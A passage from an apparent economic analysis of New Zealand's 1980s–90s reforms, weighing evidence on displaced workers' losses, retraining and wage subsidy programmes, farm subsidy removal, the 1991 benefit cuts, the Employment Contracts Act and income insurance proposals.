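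Comparing people who lost their jobs before and after the start of the 2008 recession gives a rough test of how much timing matters. Among those displaced from 2008 onwards, employment was 27 percentage points lower in the first year and 12 points lower in the fifth, compared with 22 and 6 points for those displaced earlier. When Hyslop and Townsend controlled for each worker's fixed characteristics, including ones the survey did not record, the extra harm shrank to 4 points in the first year and almost nothing by the fifth, and could have been due to chance. Part of the recession's apparent effect may therefore reflect differences in who lost their jobs.

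American evidence shows a lasting effect more clearly. Von Wachter and colleagues (2009), whose results Hyslop and Townsend also summarise, found that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs earned about 30% less at first and 20% less ten years later, with little recovery after that. Losses were somewhat smaller for people laid off when the economy was strong.

All these studies measure the gap between displaced workers and people who kept their jobs, and a slump hurts both groups. If the people who kept their jobs also lose pay, or lose their jobs a few years later as the Tomoana workers did, the gap can stay the same while everyone becomes worse off. Until 1991, minimum pay rates in awards would also have limited pay cuts for some redundant workers who found new jobs. The later studies are therefore more likely to understate how long people were out of work after 1987 than how much less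 they earned in their new jobs.

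## What retraining, wage subsidies and job referral achieved

New Zealand governments ran several schemes in these years to get unemployed people into work sooner. Economists call these active labour market programmes, as distinct from benefits. By 1995 these programmes made up 38.9% of the country's spending on labour market policy, according to Perry and Maloney. The evaluations suggest that wage subsidies and referral to vacancies shortened unemployment by some weeks on average, but that general training courses did little or even delayed people's return to work. The studies disagree about whether work experience schemes helped.

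### The programmes and who qualified

In the mid-1980s the government moved away from creating subsidised jobs, often in public bodies, and put more money into training and private employers. Its main training scheme, ACCESS, ran from 1987 to 1992, when most of the job losses happened, alongside a separate scheme, Māori ACCESS. Perry and Maloney report that officials judged ACCESS reasonably successful but complicated to run, uneven in its standards and poor value for better-educated trainees. Stolte adds in *The Measurement Of Training Opportunities Course Outcomes* that ACCESS prepared people for low-skilled work just as that work was disappearing. The main studies with comparison groups cover people who joined programmes in 1993 or later, so they do not show what ACCESS did for workers made redundant in the 1980s.

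Training Opportunities replaced ACCESS in 1993. Private firms, community trusts, polytechnics and others taught the courses, which ranged from reading and arithmetic to industry-specific skills. Trainees could earn credits towards a national qualification. According to Stolte, 21,600 people took part in 2001 at a cost of $94 million, or about $4,400 each.

The table sets out the main programmes of the 1990s.

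| Programme | What it offered | Who qualified | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Opportunities (from 1993) | Courses, mostly in classrooms | People with few or no school qualifications, registered as unemployed for 26 weeks; some recent school leavers | 21 weeks |
| Job Plus (from 1990) | Up to about $200 a week to an employer who took someone on in a permanent full-time job | People on state support, registered for 26 weeks and at a disadvantage in the local labour market | 6 months, at most a year |
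| Community Taskforce (1991–98) | Three days' work a week, mostly for a voluntary or public body, for a benefit plus $20 | People registered for 13 weeks, especially those out of work for a year | 8 to 26 weeks |
| Referral | An introduction to an employer with a vacancy | Registered job seekers | – |

Under these rules, a worker who had just been made redundant usually had to wait six months for a subsidy or a training place. The training rules also excluded many people with good school qualifications, and an employer could not claim Job Plus for someone who had worked in the business before. The government imposed the wait because many people find work within a few months without help, and paying for them would have left less money for those who could not. But the wait meant that displaced workers mostly entered these programmes after their own search had failed. Among the men Perry and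 Maloney studied, 86.5% of participants were already long-term unemployed.

Some of the programmes were also small. Until 1997 Community Taskforce had room for 2,500 people at a time. In 1992, when registered unemployment peaked at 215,562, that was one place for every 86 unemployed people.

### The problem of selection

In Perry and Maloney's study, men who joined a programme spent 71% of the year before it on the unemployment register and 22% of the year after. Men who never joined one spent 8.5% of that later year on the register. The same data could therefore suggest either that programmes greatly reduced unemployment or that they kept people unemployed.

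Both comparisons are misleading. People join a programme when their unemployment is at its worst, and some of them would have found work soon anyway, so a comparison of before and after exaggerates the benefit. Participants also had fewer qualifications and longer spells of unemployment than other job seekers, and would probably have done worse with or without help. In general:

observed gap = effect of the programme + gap that would have existed without it

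Economists call the second part selection bias. Researchers can reduce it by matching participants with similar people, as Hyslop and Townsend did for displaced workers. Perry and Maloney paired each participant with a man who had joined no programme, matching them on age, qualifications, ethnicity, region, local economic growth and past unemployment. Recent unemployment was the strongest predictor of who joined. Matching removed about four-fifths of the average measured difference between participants and the comparison group.

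Two men with the same records may still differ in health, confidence or how hard they look for work. Perry and Maloney therefore compared changes over time:

effect = change in the participant's time on the register − change in the matched man's time on the register

Suppose a participant spent 30% of his earlier years on the register and 14% of the year after the programme, a fall of 16 points. His match went from 25% to 30%, a rise of 5 points. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, −21 points. If the participant had always been less healthy than his match, that would have raised his unemployment in both periods, so it would not affect the estimate. Perry and Maloney measured earlier unemployment over the period two to four years before the programme, because the entry rules meant that nearly all participants had been unemployed in the year just before it.

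Their method cannot correct for recent, unrecorded differences between people who joined a programme and people who didn't. A man who has recently stopped drinking, or whose children have just started school, may become keener to work and join a programme for that reason. The difference is more obvious with Job Plus, because nobody could take part until an employer had agreed to hire them. The employer had met them and seen things that the records missed. This probably makes subsidies look more effective than they were. It may also make training look worse by comparison, because people no employer would take even with a subsidy were more likely to end up on a course.

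The government's measure of success did not account for how trainees were selected. Training providers had to contact former trainees exactly two months after a course, and officials judged the provider largely by how many were in a job or further education that day. Trainees counted as failures if they had enrolled in a course that had not yet started or if the provider could not find them. Stolte, who interviewed providers and officials mainly in Hamilton around 2000, found that providers felt pushed to choose the applicants who needed the least help and to steer trainees into any job available. *Evidence on Training Opportunities and related training programmes* (2011), a review by the Ministry of Social Development's Centre for Social Research and Evaluation, reports that about 30% of trainees were in full-time work after two months, but notes that this figure does not show how many would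 have found work without the course.

### Results for people who joined in 1993 and 1994

David Maré (2002), in *The Impact of Employment Policy Interventions*, studied people who received help in early 1993. He measured how much of a 156-week period they spent in contact with the employment service, either on the unemployment register or receiving employment assistance. The comparison group spent 76 weeks in contact. The table shows how participants' time in contact compared with that group's, after he adjusted for other differences between the two groups.

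| Type of help | Difference in contact (weeks) | As a share of 76 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidies | −8.9 | −12% |
| Referral to vacancies | −7.5 | −10% |
| Work experience | +15.6 | +21% |
| Training | +21.4 | +28% |

Referral did almost as well as a subsidy, although it involved no payment to the employer. The subsidy group included people on Job Plus and on Taskforce Green, which paid at least the minimum wage for a full week's work on community projects. Almost all of the training was through the Training Opportunities programme. The ministry's review quotes Maré's figure for training as 20.1 weeks, but this does not change the conclusion.

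Maré estimated that training added only 0.9 weeks to the time people spent registered as unemployed. It also added 20.5 weeks on courses or other schemes, about the length of one average course. If those weeks had replaced unemployment, trainees would have spent about 20 weeks less on the register than the comparison group. They spent about as long on it, so the courses took up time when similar people had already left the system, many of them presumably for jobs. Economists call this a lock-in effect, in which people on a course look less hard for work or turn down jobs so they can finish.

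Perry and Maloney used records from the same employment service but reached more favourable results. They studied men who were aged 26 to 49 at the start of 1989 and who joined a programme in 1993 or 1994. They left out women because the records did not show family circumstances. Their estimates, converted here from shares of a year, show the change in weeks on the register:

| Programme | Men who took part | First year after | Second year after | Third year after |
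|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job Plus | 2,792 | −10.9 | −3.4 | +0.1 |
| Community Taskforce | 222 | −8.3 | −5.1 | −1.5 |
| Training Opportunities | 1,029 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +0.9 |

All three first-year gains are statistically significant. In the second year, the gains from Job Plus and Community Taskforce are still significant, but the gain from training is not. By the third year, none of the estimates is significant. Perry and Maloney's *Economic Evaluation of the Training Opportunities Programme in New Zealand* (2008) also found that training no longer benefited men by the second year, and that some groups did not benefit consistently even in the first.

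The gains may have faded because the comparison group caught up. By the third year, participants were spending only 9% of their time on the register, so there was little unemployment left to prevent. On this reading, Job Plus got men off the register about 14 weeks sooner over three years but did not change whether they were on it at the end. That is still a gain for someone on a benefit, but some of the subsidised jobs did not last. In a 1992 survey that Perry and Maloney cite, 40% of participants had left the employer within a month of the subsidy ending, and a quarter of those who left gave redundancy as the reason.

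### Why the studies disagree on work experience

Maré found that work experience added 15.6 weeks of contact, whereas Perry and Maloney's estimates add up to 15 fewer weeks on the register. Part of this gap of about 30 weeks arises because Maré's measure counts time on a placement as contact, and an average Community Taskforce placement lasted about 17 weeks. Without those weeks, his result would be close to zero, but still not a gain.

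The rest probably has to do with who was in the sample. Perry and Maloney dropped any man who had joined another programme in the other seven years they studied. This excluded someone who finished a placement, found no job and went on to a training course, but kept someone who went straight into work, which makes the programme look better. They also dropped men from the comparison group if they had received help at any time from 1989 to 1997, which makes that group look better too. The two biases work in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is larger.

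The rule also left only 222 men in the study who had been on Community Taskforce, and the statistics reported for them imply a first-year gain of between about 3 and 14 weeks. Maré included people who had joined several programmes, so his sample was closer to the people the scheme served. His result deserves more weight, though it does not settle whether work experience held people back after their placements ended.

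A 1999 evaluation found that many Community Taskforce projects were routine maintenance that the host organisation would have needed anyway. Such work has some value to a school or park, but may do little to persuade another employer to hire the person who did it.

### People who had been out of work for less time

Perry and Maloney's most relevant estimate for redundant workers covers the small group of participants who were not yet long-term unemployed. Job Plus reduced their time on the unemployment register by 0.3 weeks in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero. It reduced the time by 11.5 weeks for long-term unemployed men. Training did not measurably help the shorter-term group either.

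There were only about 320 such men on Job Plus, and they were unusual, since the normal rules required 26 weeks on the register. But the difference makes sense, because people who have recently worked are more likely to find a job without help, so a subsidy for hiring them often pays for something that would have happened anyway. The six-month wait therefore probably saved money, though it left displaced workers without the subsidy at first.

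Job Plus also seemed to help men without qualifications more than men with post-school qualifications, reducing their time on the register in the first year by 13 weeks, compared with 10. Perry and Maloney suggest that a subsidised job gives unskilled people their first useful experience, while a short course does not make up for a lack of schooling. The claim about short courses is weaker, because their estimates for training hardly differ between the groups.

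### Training with and without a job at the end

The Centre for Social Research and Evaluation later followed 10,038 people who began Training Opportunities between 2000 and 2002, and a matched comparison group. Over six and a half years, trainees spent 2.7 years on neither benefits nor employment programmes. That was 1.6 weeks less than the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trainees fell 2.6 weeks behind during the course and made up only one week afterwards.

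Many trainees went on to more training. After the 15 weeks of the original course, they spent 11 weeks longer on further courses than the comparison group. They did not spend significantly more time in tertiary study, although increasing it was one of the programme's aims. Most also earned few credits towards a qualification. Between 1999 and 2007, trainees earned an average of 22 credits per placement, equivalent to about 220 hours of study, and 30% earned none.

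In a small 1999 survey cited by the centre, all 52 former trainees were positive about the programme. But those who did not go on to a job or more study said their new confidence had worn off within three to six months and their industry knowledge was out of date within a year. The survey had no comparison group, but it may help explain why the benefits Perry and Maloney found did not last.

Training did better when a job was waiting. Straight 2 Work, which began in 2004, trained people for up to 12 weeks for vacancies in industries short of staff. Over two and a half years, participants spent 7.5 weeks more off benefits and programmes than their comparison group. Job Plus Training, which paid for training before or during a particular job, increased time off benefits and programmes by 15.2 weeks over six and a half years. By contrast, Training Opportunities reduced that time by 6.4 weeks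 over four and a half years.

Here, too, employers or officials had picked the participants for a specific vacancy, so part of the advantage may reflect who was picked rather than the training. These schemes also suited people who needed only a short course. The centre notes that Straight 2 Work gave far fewer hours of literacy and numeracy teaching than low-skilled learners needed, because employers wanted their vacancies filled soon. A former freezing worker who could not read well might have needed a long course to qualify for most jobs, and long courses have the largest lock-in effect.

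The centre grouped trainees by their risk of staying on a benefit for a long time, and Training Opportunities did the most harm to those at lowest risk. Over six and a half years, the course reduced the time they spent off benefits and programmes by 14.3 weeks. The reduction was 6.9 weeks for the medium-risk group, and the course had no significant effect on the high-risk group. A redundant worker with a steady employment record would probably be in the low-risk group, at least while other employers were hiring.

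### Training in booms and slumps

Training Opportunities became more harmful as the economy grew in the 2000s. The table shows, by the year people joined, the Centre for Social Research and Evaluation's estimates of how the programme changed the number of weeks they spent free of benefits and employment programmes.

| Year joined | Effect after one year | Effect after three years | Comparison group's weeks free in first two years | Low-risk trainees |
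|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | −3.1 | −2.0 | 29.1 | 28% |
| 2002 | −4.1 | −4.5 | 30.2 | 29% |
| 2003 | −5.4 | −7.0 | 34.5 | 33% |
| 2004 | −5.9 | −9.5 | 35.6 | 33% |
| 2005 | −5.6 | −10.0 | 34.9 | 34% |
| 2006 | −8.4 | – | 37.0 | 37% |
| 2007 | −5.8 | – | – | 40% |

When jobs are plentiful, a person on a course misses more chances to work, and employers will hire unskilled people without the extra training. The trend also arose because courses became longer and providers with contracts to fill took more people who could have found work without a course.

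The same reasoning suggests that people should give up less by training in a slump. Few unemployed people were finding work in 1991, so someone who spent 21 weeks in a classroom then missed fewer chances of a job than a trainee in 2005. People who trained in the worst years could also have finished in time for the recovery. But the trainees Maré studied started in early 1993, when unemployment was still close to its peak, and they still fell well behind the comparison group. Unemployment fell quickly over the next two years, though, so they may have been on courses just as employers began to hire again. A course that began in 1990 might have had a better result, but these studies cannot test that.

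### What the ministry funds now

The government ended Training Opportunities around 2010, partly because of this evidence. It now spends more on programmes that place people directly in jobs. *Effectiveness of MSD employment assistance* (de Boer, 2025) estimates that the Ministry of Social Development spent $845 million on employment assistance in the year to June 2024. The ministry had enough evidence to rate programmes receiving half of that money. About 91% of the rated spending went to programmes it considers effective or promising, and none to programmes it considers harmful. Those rated effective include Flexi-wage, a hiring subsidy like Job Plus, as well as job placement services and Skills for Industry, which trains people for identified jobs.

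These ratings are more generous than they sound. The ministry rates a programme effective if it clearly improves any one of five outcomes and worsens none, however small the improvement or high the cost. The outcomes are employment, income, qualifications, time in prison or under other corrections supervision, and benefit payments. One of the larger items, at $27.5 million, is a rule that makes unemployed people reapply for their benefit every year. De Boer rates it effective because people left state assistance, but notes that the ministry has not yet estimated whether they found work or had higher incomes.

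A good rating does not guarantee funding either. Training for Work, a set of short courses for people likely to stay on a benefit, has consistently raised participants' employment and income, yet spending on it fell from $35.6 million in 2014/15 to $252,000 in 2023/24. The Ministry of Social Development's *Effectiveness of MSD employment assistance 2023/2024* mentions a catalogue of 310 programmes and services that have operated since 1990. Earlier evaluations partly determined which of these are still running, so their record is a poor guide to how a new programme set up in a hurry after mass redundancies would perform.

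### Jobs taken from other applicants

All these studies estimate a programme's effect on the people who took part, but not on anyone else. Suppose an employer has one vacancy and two equally good applicants. If one comes with a subsidy, the employer hires that person, and the other stays unemployed. A matched study would credit the programme with helping someone into work, although the subsidy did not change the number of people employed. If the rejected applicant is in the comparison group, the estimated benefit is even larger.

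Someone who gets work through an employment programme may take a job that another jobseeker would have got. De Boer calls this substitution and considers it most likely in job placement programmes, the type that did best in New Zealand. Subsidised firms can also take business from competitors, which then employ fewer people. Perry and Maloney assume that neither happens, but they cite a study of two Dutch subsidies that allowed for both effects and still found that long-term unemployed people became more likely to find work.

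Substitution was probably common in New Zealand during the slump. By Irvine's figures, hiring barely rose even though the number of unemployed people had doubled. With so few openings, a subsidy or referral would often have decided who got a job the employer would have filled anyway.

Even without substitution, the programmes would have had to be very large to offset the job losses. One percentage point of unemployment was about 17,000 people out of work for a year. At Maré's estimate of 8.9 weeks saved per person, preventing that much unemployment would have taken around 100,000 subsidised placements. The unemployment rate had risen by more than six points.

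Helping long-term unemployed people get hired ahead of others can still be worthwhile, because long spells out of work do the most harm, but someone else then waits longer for a job. Workers could not normally qualify for Job Plus in the first months after a redundancy, and might lose a vacancy to someone who did.

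## What redundancy pay, farm aid and benefit cuts achieved

In the first months after a redundancy, before most training places and hiring subsidies became available, a worker had to live on severance pay, savings, a partner's wage or the unemployment benefit. The Labour government paid severance to state employees and gave some help to farmers. The National government that followed cut benefits and abolished the award system, expecting both changes to move people into work. Researchers have estimated the effect of the benefit cuts in some detail. The evidence on abolishing the award system is weaker, and hardly anyone seems to have measured what severance or farm aid achieved.

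### Severance for state workers

The government announced its terms for state employees in late February 1987, five weeks before the new corporations took over. Riddell reported in *National attacks State job 'mismanagement'* that staff could move to another job or take voluntary severance. Stan Rodger said compulsory redundancy was a remote possibility, but that the government had to consider it because it could not keep paying people who had no work and refused both options. Roger Douglas said the burden was falling disproportionately on forestry wage workers, and promised them special assistance from the government as their employer.

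Bill Birch, the opposition's industrial spokesman, said the package would keep people in jobs artificially until the September election and then retire them. He also called it a subsidy to forestry that might lead Australia to put duties on New Zealand's exports. Rodger replied that the opposition could not accuse the government of both neglecting its workers and protecting them too much.

A leaked telex shows that the forestry workers had little time. *Forestry promises 'broken'* reports that the Forest Service planned to shut down all wage-worker operations on 25 March, pay the workers that afternoon up to the end of the month, and send home anyone who was not essential. About 3,000 people were affected. Jim Bolger, the leader of the opposition, expected half or more of them to get no offer of work. The forests minister, Koro Wetere, said they could all choose between voluntary severance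 and a job in one of the new state corporations. If so, David Lange had kept his promise of no compulsory redundancies, since anyone who left had chosen to, though a worker whose new job would be far from home did not have much of a choice.

There seems to be no study of whether severance pay helped these workers find jobs. The money could have paid for a move or given them time to look for a suitable job, but it could also have let them put off looking. Comparing those who took it with those who stayed would not show whether it helped, because people who expected to get another job or were close to retirement had the most reason to accept.

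The government also set up a Social Impact Unit to deal with the effects of corporatisation on communities, and the Housing Corporation, a state agency, offered to buy the houses of workers who moved away. This helped families who could not find a buyer, but it reportedly lowered prices for those who stayed. That is plausible, because in a small town a few dozen extra houses for sale can outnumber the buyers. House prices fell steeply in the worst-hit areas, but they would have fallen without the scheme too, and nobody appears to have worked out how much of the fall the scheme caused.

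### The claim that 1% of farms failed

Farmers are the usual example of a group that suddenly lost its protection and recovered. Subsidies made up nearly 40% of the average sheep and beef farmer's gross income before the reforms, according to a chapter on family farming in *Deep Roots* (Tudor Rose). Officials predicted 8,000 farm failures, but only about 800 farms, or 1% of the total, faced forced sales, according to the same chapter.

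Nick Clark of the lobby group Federated Farmers gives that figure a different meaning in *What Happened When New Zealand Got Rid of Government Subsidies for Farmers* (2016), an article in The Daily Signal, an American conservative news outlet. He says about 800 farms, or 1%, took an "exit grant" for farmers who wanted to leave. The book gives no source for its version, which leaves only Clark's statement, made about 30 years later. Farmers could take the grant without a lender forcing them to sell, or sell under pressure from a bank without taking it, so the true number of forced sales could be higher or lower.

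The prediction of 8,000 failures may have a similar history. If 800 farms were 1% of the total, 8,000 would be 10%. *UK farming and subsidies*, a blog post by the British accountancy firm Larking Gowen, mentions a 1986 Reserve Bank bulletin which suggested that 10% of farmers were in a critical financial state. If the prediction came from that figure, someone turned an estimate of farms in trouble into a forecast of failures, which makes the outcome look more surprising than it was.

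Many farmers were in trouble. Te Ara's *A sunset industry* reports that the return on a lamb fell by half in 1985–86 and that the value of grazing farms fell by 32% between 1982 and 1988. *Farm Subsidy Reform Dividends* reports that interest rates on farm loans rose from 11% or less to around 25% just as the subsidies ended, and attributes much of the fall in incomes and land prices to the extra interest. Suppose a farmer owed $340,000 on a farm worth $500,000. A 32% fall would reduce the farm's value to $340,000 and leave the farmer with no equity, while the yearly interest bill could rise from $37,400 to $85,000.

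Direct aid was too small to explain why most farms survived. Clark describes minimal financial assistance and "no substantive government effort to soften the effect of change", apart from the grant and some funding for a trust that advised farmers on whether to stay in business. The state-owned Rural Bank also wrote down part of some farmers' debts, which would have helped people who stayed, but there seems to be no estimate of how many of them would have failed without the write-downs.

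The devaluation helped farmers mainly before the worst years. According to an article in the American farm economics magazine Choices, farmers gained in 1984 and 1985 from the lower currency, good world prices for beef, wool and dairy products, and the remaining price support for sheep meat. From late 1985 to 1988, the New Zealand dollar rose again, meat prices failed to improve and interest rates stayed high. Farmers' only gains in those years came from lower processing charges and slower growth in costs.

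The remaining explanations involve the lenders and the farmers themselves. Lenders had good reason to wait before forcing sales. A bank that forced the sale of the farm in the example would have recovered its money only if it found a buyer at $340,000, and selling many farms at once would have lowered the price. Farming families also found other income, often because one partner took a job in town. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes with figures showing how much it mattered.

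Even an accurate count of failed farms would leave out most of the jobs lost. A family could keep its farm by doing without hired workers, buying less in town and sending fewer lambs to the meat plant. Vitalis, in *Agricultural subsidy reform and its implications for sustainable development*, judges that the short-term social harm was relatively muted, but the closure of the Whakatu plant alone put about 2,000 people out of work, more than twice the number of farms in the 1% figure. The Daily Signal reports that much of the dislocation happened in rural communities. Most meat workers had only their wages, while farmers owned land and could borrow, wait or sell.

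### The 1991 benefit cuts

The National government reduced benefits by about 10% on average in April 1991, when unemployment was close to its peak. The maximum unemployment benefit fell by 25% for single people aged 20 to 24 without children, but by 3% for married couples without children. The government also gave itself the power to refuse a benefit for up to 26 weeks, rather than 6, to anyone who had left a job voluntarily or been dismissed for misconduct. In 1992 it began raising the pension age from 60 to 65.

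These differences between groups allowed the economist Tim Maloney to estimate what the cuts did. If only the recession and recovery were changing people's behaviour, there would be no particular reason for the groups with the largest cuts to start looking for work in greater numbers than others. Maloney (1997), in *The Impact of Recent Welfare Reforms on Labor Supply Behavior*, used over 928,000 survey responses from 1987 to 1995. He grouped people by traits such as age, sex, marital status and number of children, and worked out what each group could receive in benefits or earn from full-time work. After allowing for those traits and for conditions in each quarter, he found:

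change in participation rate (points) = 6.4 × change in income from full-time work − 11.3 × change in income from not working

Both incomes are weekly, after tax, and in hundreds of 1995 dollars. The average maximum benefit fell by $24.27 a week between 1990 and 1995, so the second term gives a rise in participation of 11.3 × 0.2427, or 2.74 percentage points. The table adds the other changes.

| Change, 1990–95 | Participation (points) | Hours supplied per week | Participation or study (points) |
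|---|---|---|---|
| Lower maximum benefits | +2.74 | +1.22 | +4.34 |
| Lower partial benefits for full-time workers | −0.33 | −0.12 | −0.38 |
| Minimum age for main benefits raised to 18 | −0.25 | −0.16 | +0.21 |
| Higher pension age | +0.99 | +0.39 | +1.01 |
| Total | +3.15 | +1.33 | +5.18 |

Almost a third of the total comes directly from the higher pension age. Some of the first row also comes from that change, because people aged 60 to 64 who lost their pension could get only the lower unemployment benefit, and Maloney counts that as a fall in their maximum benefit. The effect of the April 1991 cuts on younger people was therefore smaller than the total.

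The participation rate includes unemployed people, so a rise does not by itself mean that more people had jobs. The figure of 1.33 hours has the same problem, because it measures the hours people offered to work, including many that no employer was paying for. Maloney had no record of how long unemployed people wanted to work, so he assumed they wanted the same hours as employed people in their group.

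A later study by Maloney, summarised by Stillman and colleagues, found that the benefit reforms raised the official unemployment rate by nearly a quarter of a percentage point. Together with the 1997 estimate, this gives a rough idea of how many of the people who joined the labour force had jobs. Suppose 75 out of every 100 people are in the labour force and 8% of those are unemployed, so 69 have jobs and 6 are unemployed. If participation rises to 78.15% and unemployment to 8.25%, about 71.7 have jobs and 6.4 are unemployed. On these figures, roughly six out of seven of the extra participants were in work.

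That is a better result than critics of the cuts might expect, but it covers a period ending in 1995, after two years of strong recovery. National labour force participation kept falling until the end of 1992, from just under 64% at the time of the cuts to 63%, and employers were hiring few extra people. The main effect of the cuts was probably more applicants for each job at first, and higher employment later.

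The method could also exaggerate the gains, because it assumes that booms and slumps affect all groups equally. Young single people had the largest cuts, and if they also benefited most from the recovery, some of that recovery would look like an effect of the cuts. Maloney adds that the extra supply of workers may have lowered wages. If the extra supply caused the whole 2.2% fall in real full-time earnings over the period, the total effect on participation would drop from 3.15 percentage points to 2.36.

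None of these estimates applies specifically to displaced workers, and the study was not designed to measure hardship. A person who responded to the cut by finding a job may have ended up better off, but someone who looked just as hard and found nothing was about $1,260 a year poorer, based on the average reduction.

### Whether the Employment Contracts Act created jobs

Employment grew quickly after the Employment Contracts Act of May 1991, and supporters gave the law much of the credit. Kasper wrote of a "Kiwi job-creation machine" that had raised employment by over 10% between 1991 and 1995. Kerr (1997), in *The New Zealand Employment Contracts Act*, put the gain at about 17% by 1996, while unemployment fell from 11% to 6%. Kerr, who led the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, conceded that economy-wide forces produced these trends. His footnotes also give an employment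 growth rate of 2.2% a year, which would add up to between 11% and 14% over the period, less than the 17% he reported.

Opponents could get the opposite result by choosing other dates. In a press statement, the New Zealand Government's *ECA* (2000), Labour minister Margaret Wilson said the number of jobless people had risen 26% under the Act, from 175,900 in December 1990 to 222,200 in December 1999. Her comparison starts five months before the Act became law, when the labour market was still getting worse, and ends after a second downturn. Kerr's starts near the worst of the slump, so almost any recovery would have looked impressive.

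A more useful test is whether the recovery's timing and character match what the law would produce. In *Some Macroeconomics of the Employment Contracts Act*, Easton points out that the economy shrank or stagnated until late 1992, and that employment began to rise sharply only in mid-1993, two years after the Act. He attributes the expansion to a lower real exchange rate, better export prices and growth abroad, especially in Australia. Supporters of the Act could reply that employers needed time to negotiate new contracts and change how they worked. But the causes Easton identifies would have increased hiring under the old law too.

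He also argues that the Act should have made firms more productive. In his figures, growth in output per worker fell from 2.2% a year in the five years before 1990/91 to 0.8% a year in the five years after. Other sources give different results, but the figures cover different years and use different measures. Kerr gives around 2% a year for 1991–96. Brian Fallow, a journalist at the New Zealand Herald, cites OECD data showing 0.5% a year from 1990. The New Zealand Initiative (2022), a think tank that supports free markets, uses OECD figures for output per hour to argue that performance improved after 1991, including relative to Australia.

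Kerr notes that the Act could have increased employment even if productivity grew slowly. If 90 workers each produce $50,000 a year and a new law leads employers to hire ten less skilled people who each produce $30,000, average output falls to $48,000 even though total output rises. Easton's figures are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the Act transformed how firms worked than against the claim that it helped unskilled people find jobs. Kerr reports that employment rose by 28% among Māori and 40% among Pacific Islanders in the five years to June 1996. But these groups had suffered some of the largest job losses in the slump, so a recovery alone would have brought large gains.

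Estimates of the law's own effect are smaller. *The Employment Contracts Act and its economic impact*, a summary of research from the mid-1990s, attributes at least one-sixth of employment growth between 1991 and 1995 to the Act and finds no significant effect on average wages. If employment grew by 10%, as Kasper reports, one-sixth would be about 25,000 jobs, compared with more than 180,000 people unemployed at the peak. Philip Morrison, cited by Stillman and colleagues, thought the Act had a negligible effect on the labour market's efficiency and merely redistributed existing employment.

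Even the modest estimates are based on little data. Maloney tried to measure the Act's effects on jobs and wages using the share of workers who belonged to unions, which fell steeply after 1991. Easton objects that the study's 30 quarterly figures for union membership came from only eight actual measurements, six from before the Act and two from after. Maloney estimated the values in between by interpolation. The margin of error in a simple average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so treating 8 as 30 would make it look about half its true size. The before and after figures also came from different sources, and many unions had overstated their membership under the old law. A change in how members were counted could therefore look like an effect of the Act.

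The Act took effect within weeks of the benefit cuts, which makes their effects even harder to separate. The timing of the recovery and the size of the available estimates suggest that renewed spending and exports explain most of the fall in unemployment, and that the Act contributed a smaller, uncertain part. Pay did not clearly rise in real terms. Fallow reports that wage rates and consumer prices both rose by 11.3% between December 1992 and June 1999.

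### The insurance New Zealand did not have

*Support for Displaced Workers* (2019), a briefing by MBIE, the ministry responsible for employment policy, describes New Zealand as unusual in the OECD for having neither compulsory redundancy pay nor comprehensive unemployment insurance. Around half of redundant workers receive some payment, but the most vulnerable often miss out.

Welfare benefits depend on the income of the whole household, so a worker who loses a job may get no main benefit if their partner earns even a modest wage. Insurance would pay that worker a share of the lost wage whatever the partner earned. MBIE believed the limited support probably contributed to the large pay cuts New Zealanders take after losing a job, presumably because people without an income accept the first job they find. That inference is reasonable, but MBIE did not test it in the briefing.

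Private insurers have not solved the problem. People who expect to lose their jobs are the most likely to buy cover, which raises its price and drives others away, and people with generous cover may look less hard for work. Schemes abroad address both difficulties by making everyone contribute and requiring claimants to look for jobs. Charging higher premiums to firms that lay off many people can also give them a reason to retrain or redeploy workers instead. In 2017 the OECD recommended a scheme funded from payrolls, but as of 2019 officials had still not carefully examined how one might work.

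In February 2022 the Labour government, the employers' group BusinessNZ and the Council of Trade Unions jointly proposed an income insurance scheme. It would have paid 80% of previous earnings, up to a limit, for up to six months to people who were made redundant or had to stop work because of illness or disability. In a redundancy, the employer would also have had to give four weeks' notice and then pay 80% of wages for another four weeks. Workers and employers would each have paid a levy of about 1.39% of wages. Someone earning $60,000 would have paid $834 a year and could have received up to $24,000 from the scheme after losing a job.

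The levy made the scheme easy to attack when living costs were rising quickly. The National Party called it a jobs tax. Chris Hipkins shelved it in February 2023, soon after he became prime minister, and said economic conditions would have to improve significantly before it went any further. The National-led government elected later that year stopped work on it.

Six months of payments at 80% of earnings comes to 0.4 of a year's earnings. The displaced workers Hyslop and Townsend studied lost about one and a half years' earnings over five years, so even the full amount would have replaced only about a quarter of the typical loss. The scheme would have helped households most in the first months, when they had no wage. It would not have made up for lower pay in the next job, which accounts for much of the loss in later years.

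### Paying people who take a lower wage

Wage insurance addresses that second loss by paying part of the difference between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one, so the money starts only when the person finds work. The United States has offered it to some workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs because of imports, as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. For most of the programme's life, it covered half the gap for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, for people whose new job paid less than $50,000. A worker who went from $60,000 to $46,000 would have received $7,000 in the first year and $3,000 early in the second.

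In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, the economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive measured the programme's effect by comparing workers just old enough to qualify with those slightly too young. The two groups were otherwise much alike. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The economists also estimate that the programme paid for itself.

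The higher total earnings suggest that, on average, a subsidy for accepting lower pay did not push people into poor jobs that left them worse off in the long run. The result is especially relevant to older workers, who had the largest and most lasting losses in New Zealand.

Wage insurance would have been less useful in Huntly in 1987. It rewards people for taking a job sooner, but there were so few vacancies that it might mainly have changed who got them, like a hiring subsidy. The American estimates may include some of this effect too.

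## Whether speed itself did the harm

Between 1985 and 1992 New Zealand lost 5.6% of its jobs, while Australia, which was opening its economy more slowly, added 14.6%. Differences in how the two countries set wages and fought inflation may also have contributed to this gap, which critics of the New Zealand programme often attribute to speed. The reforms that New Zealand made more slowly also eliminated many jobs. Speed probably explains less than half of the rise in New Zealand's unemployment, although no study seems to have measured its share directly.

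### Australia's slower route

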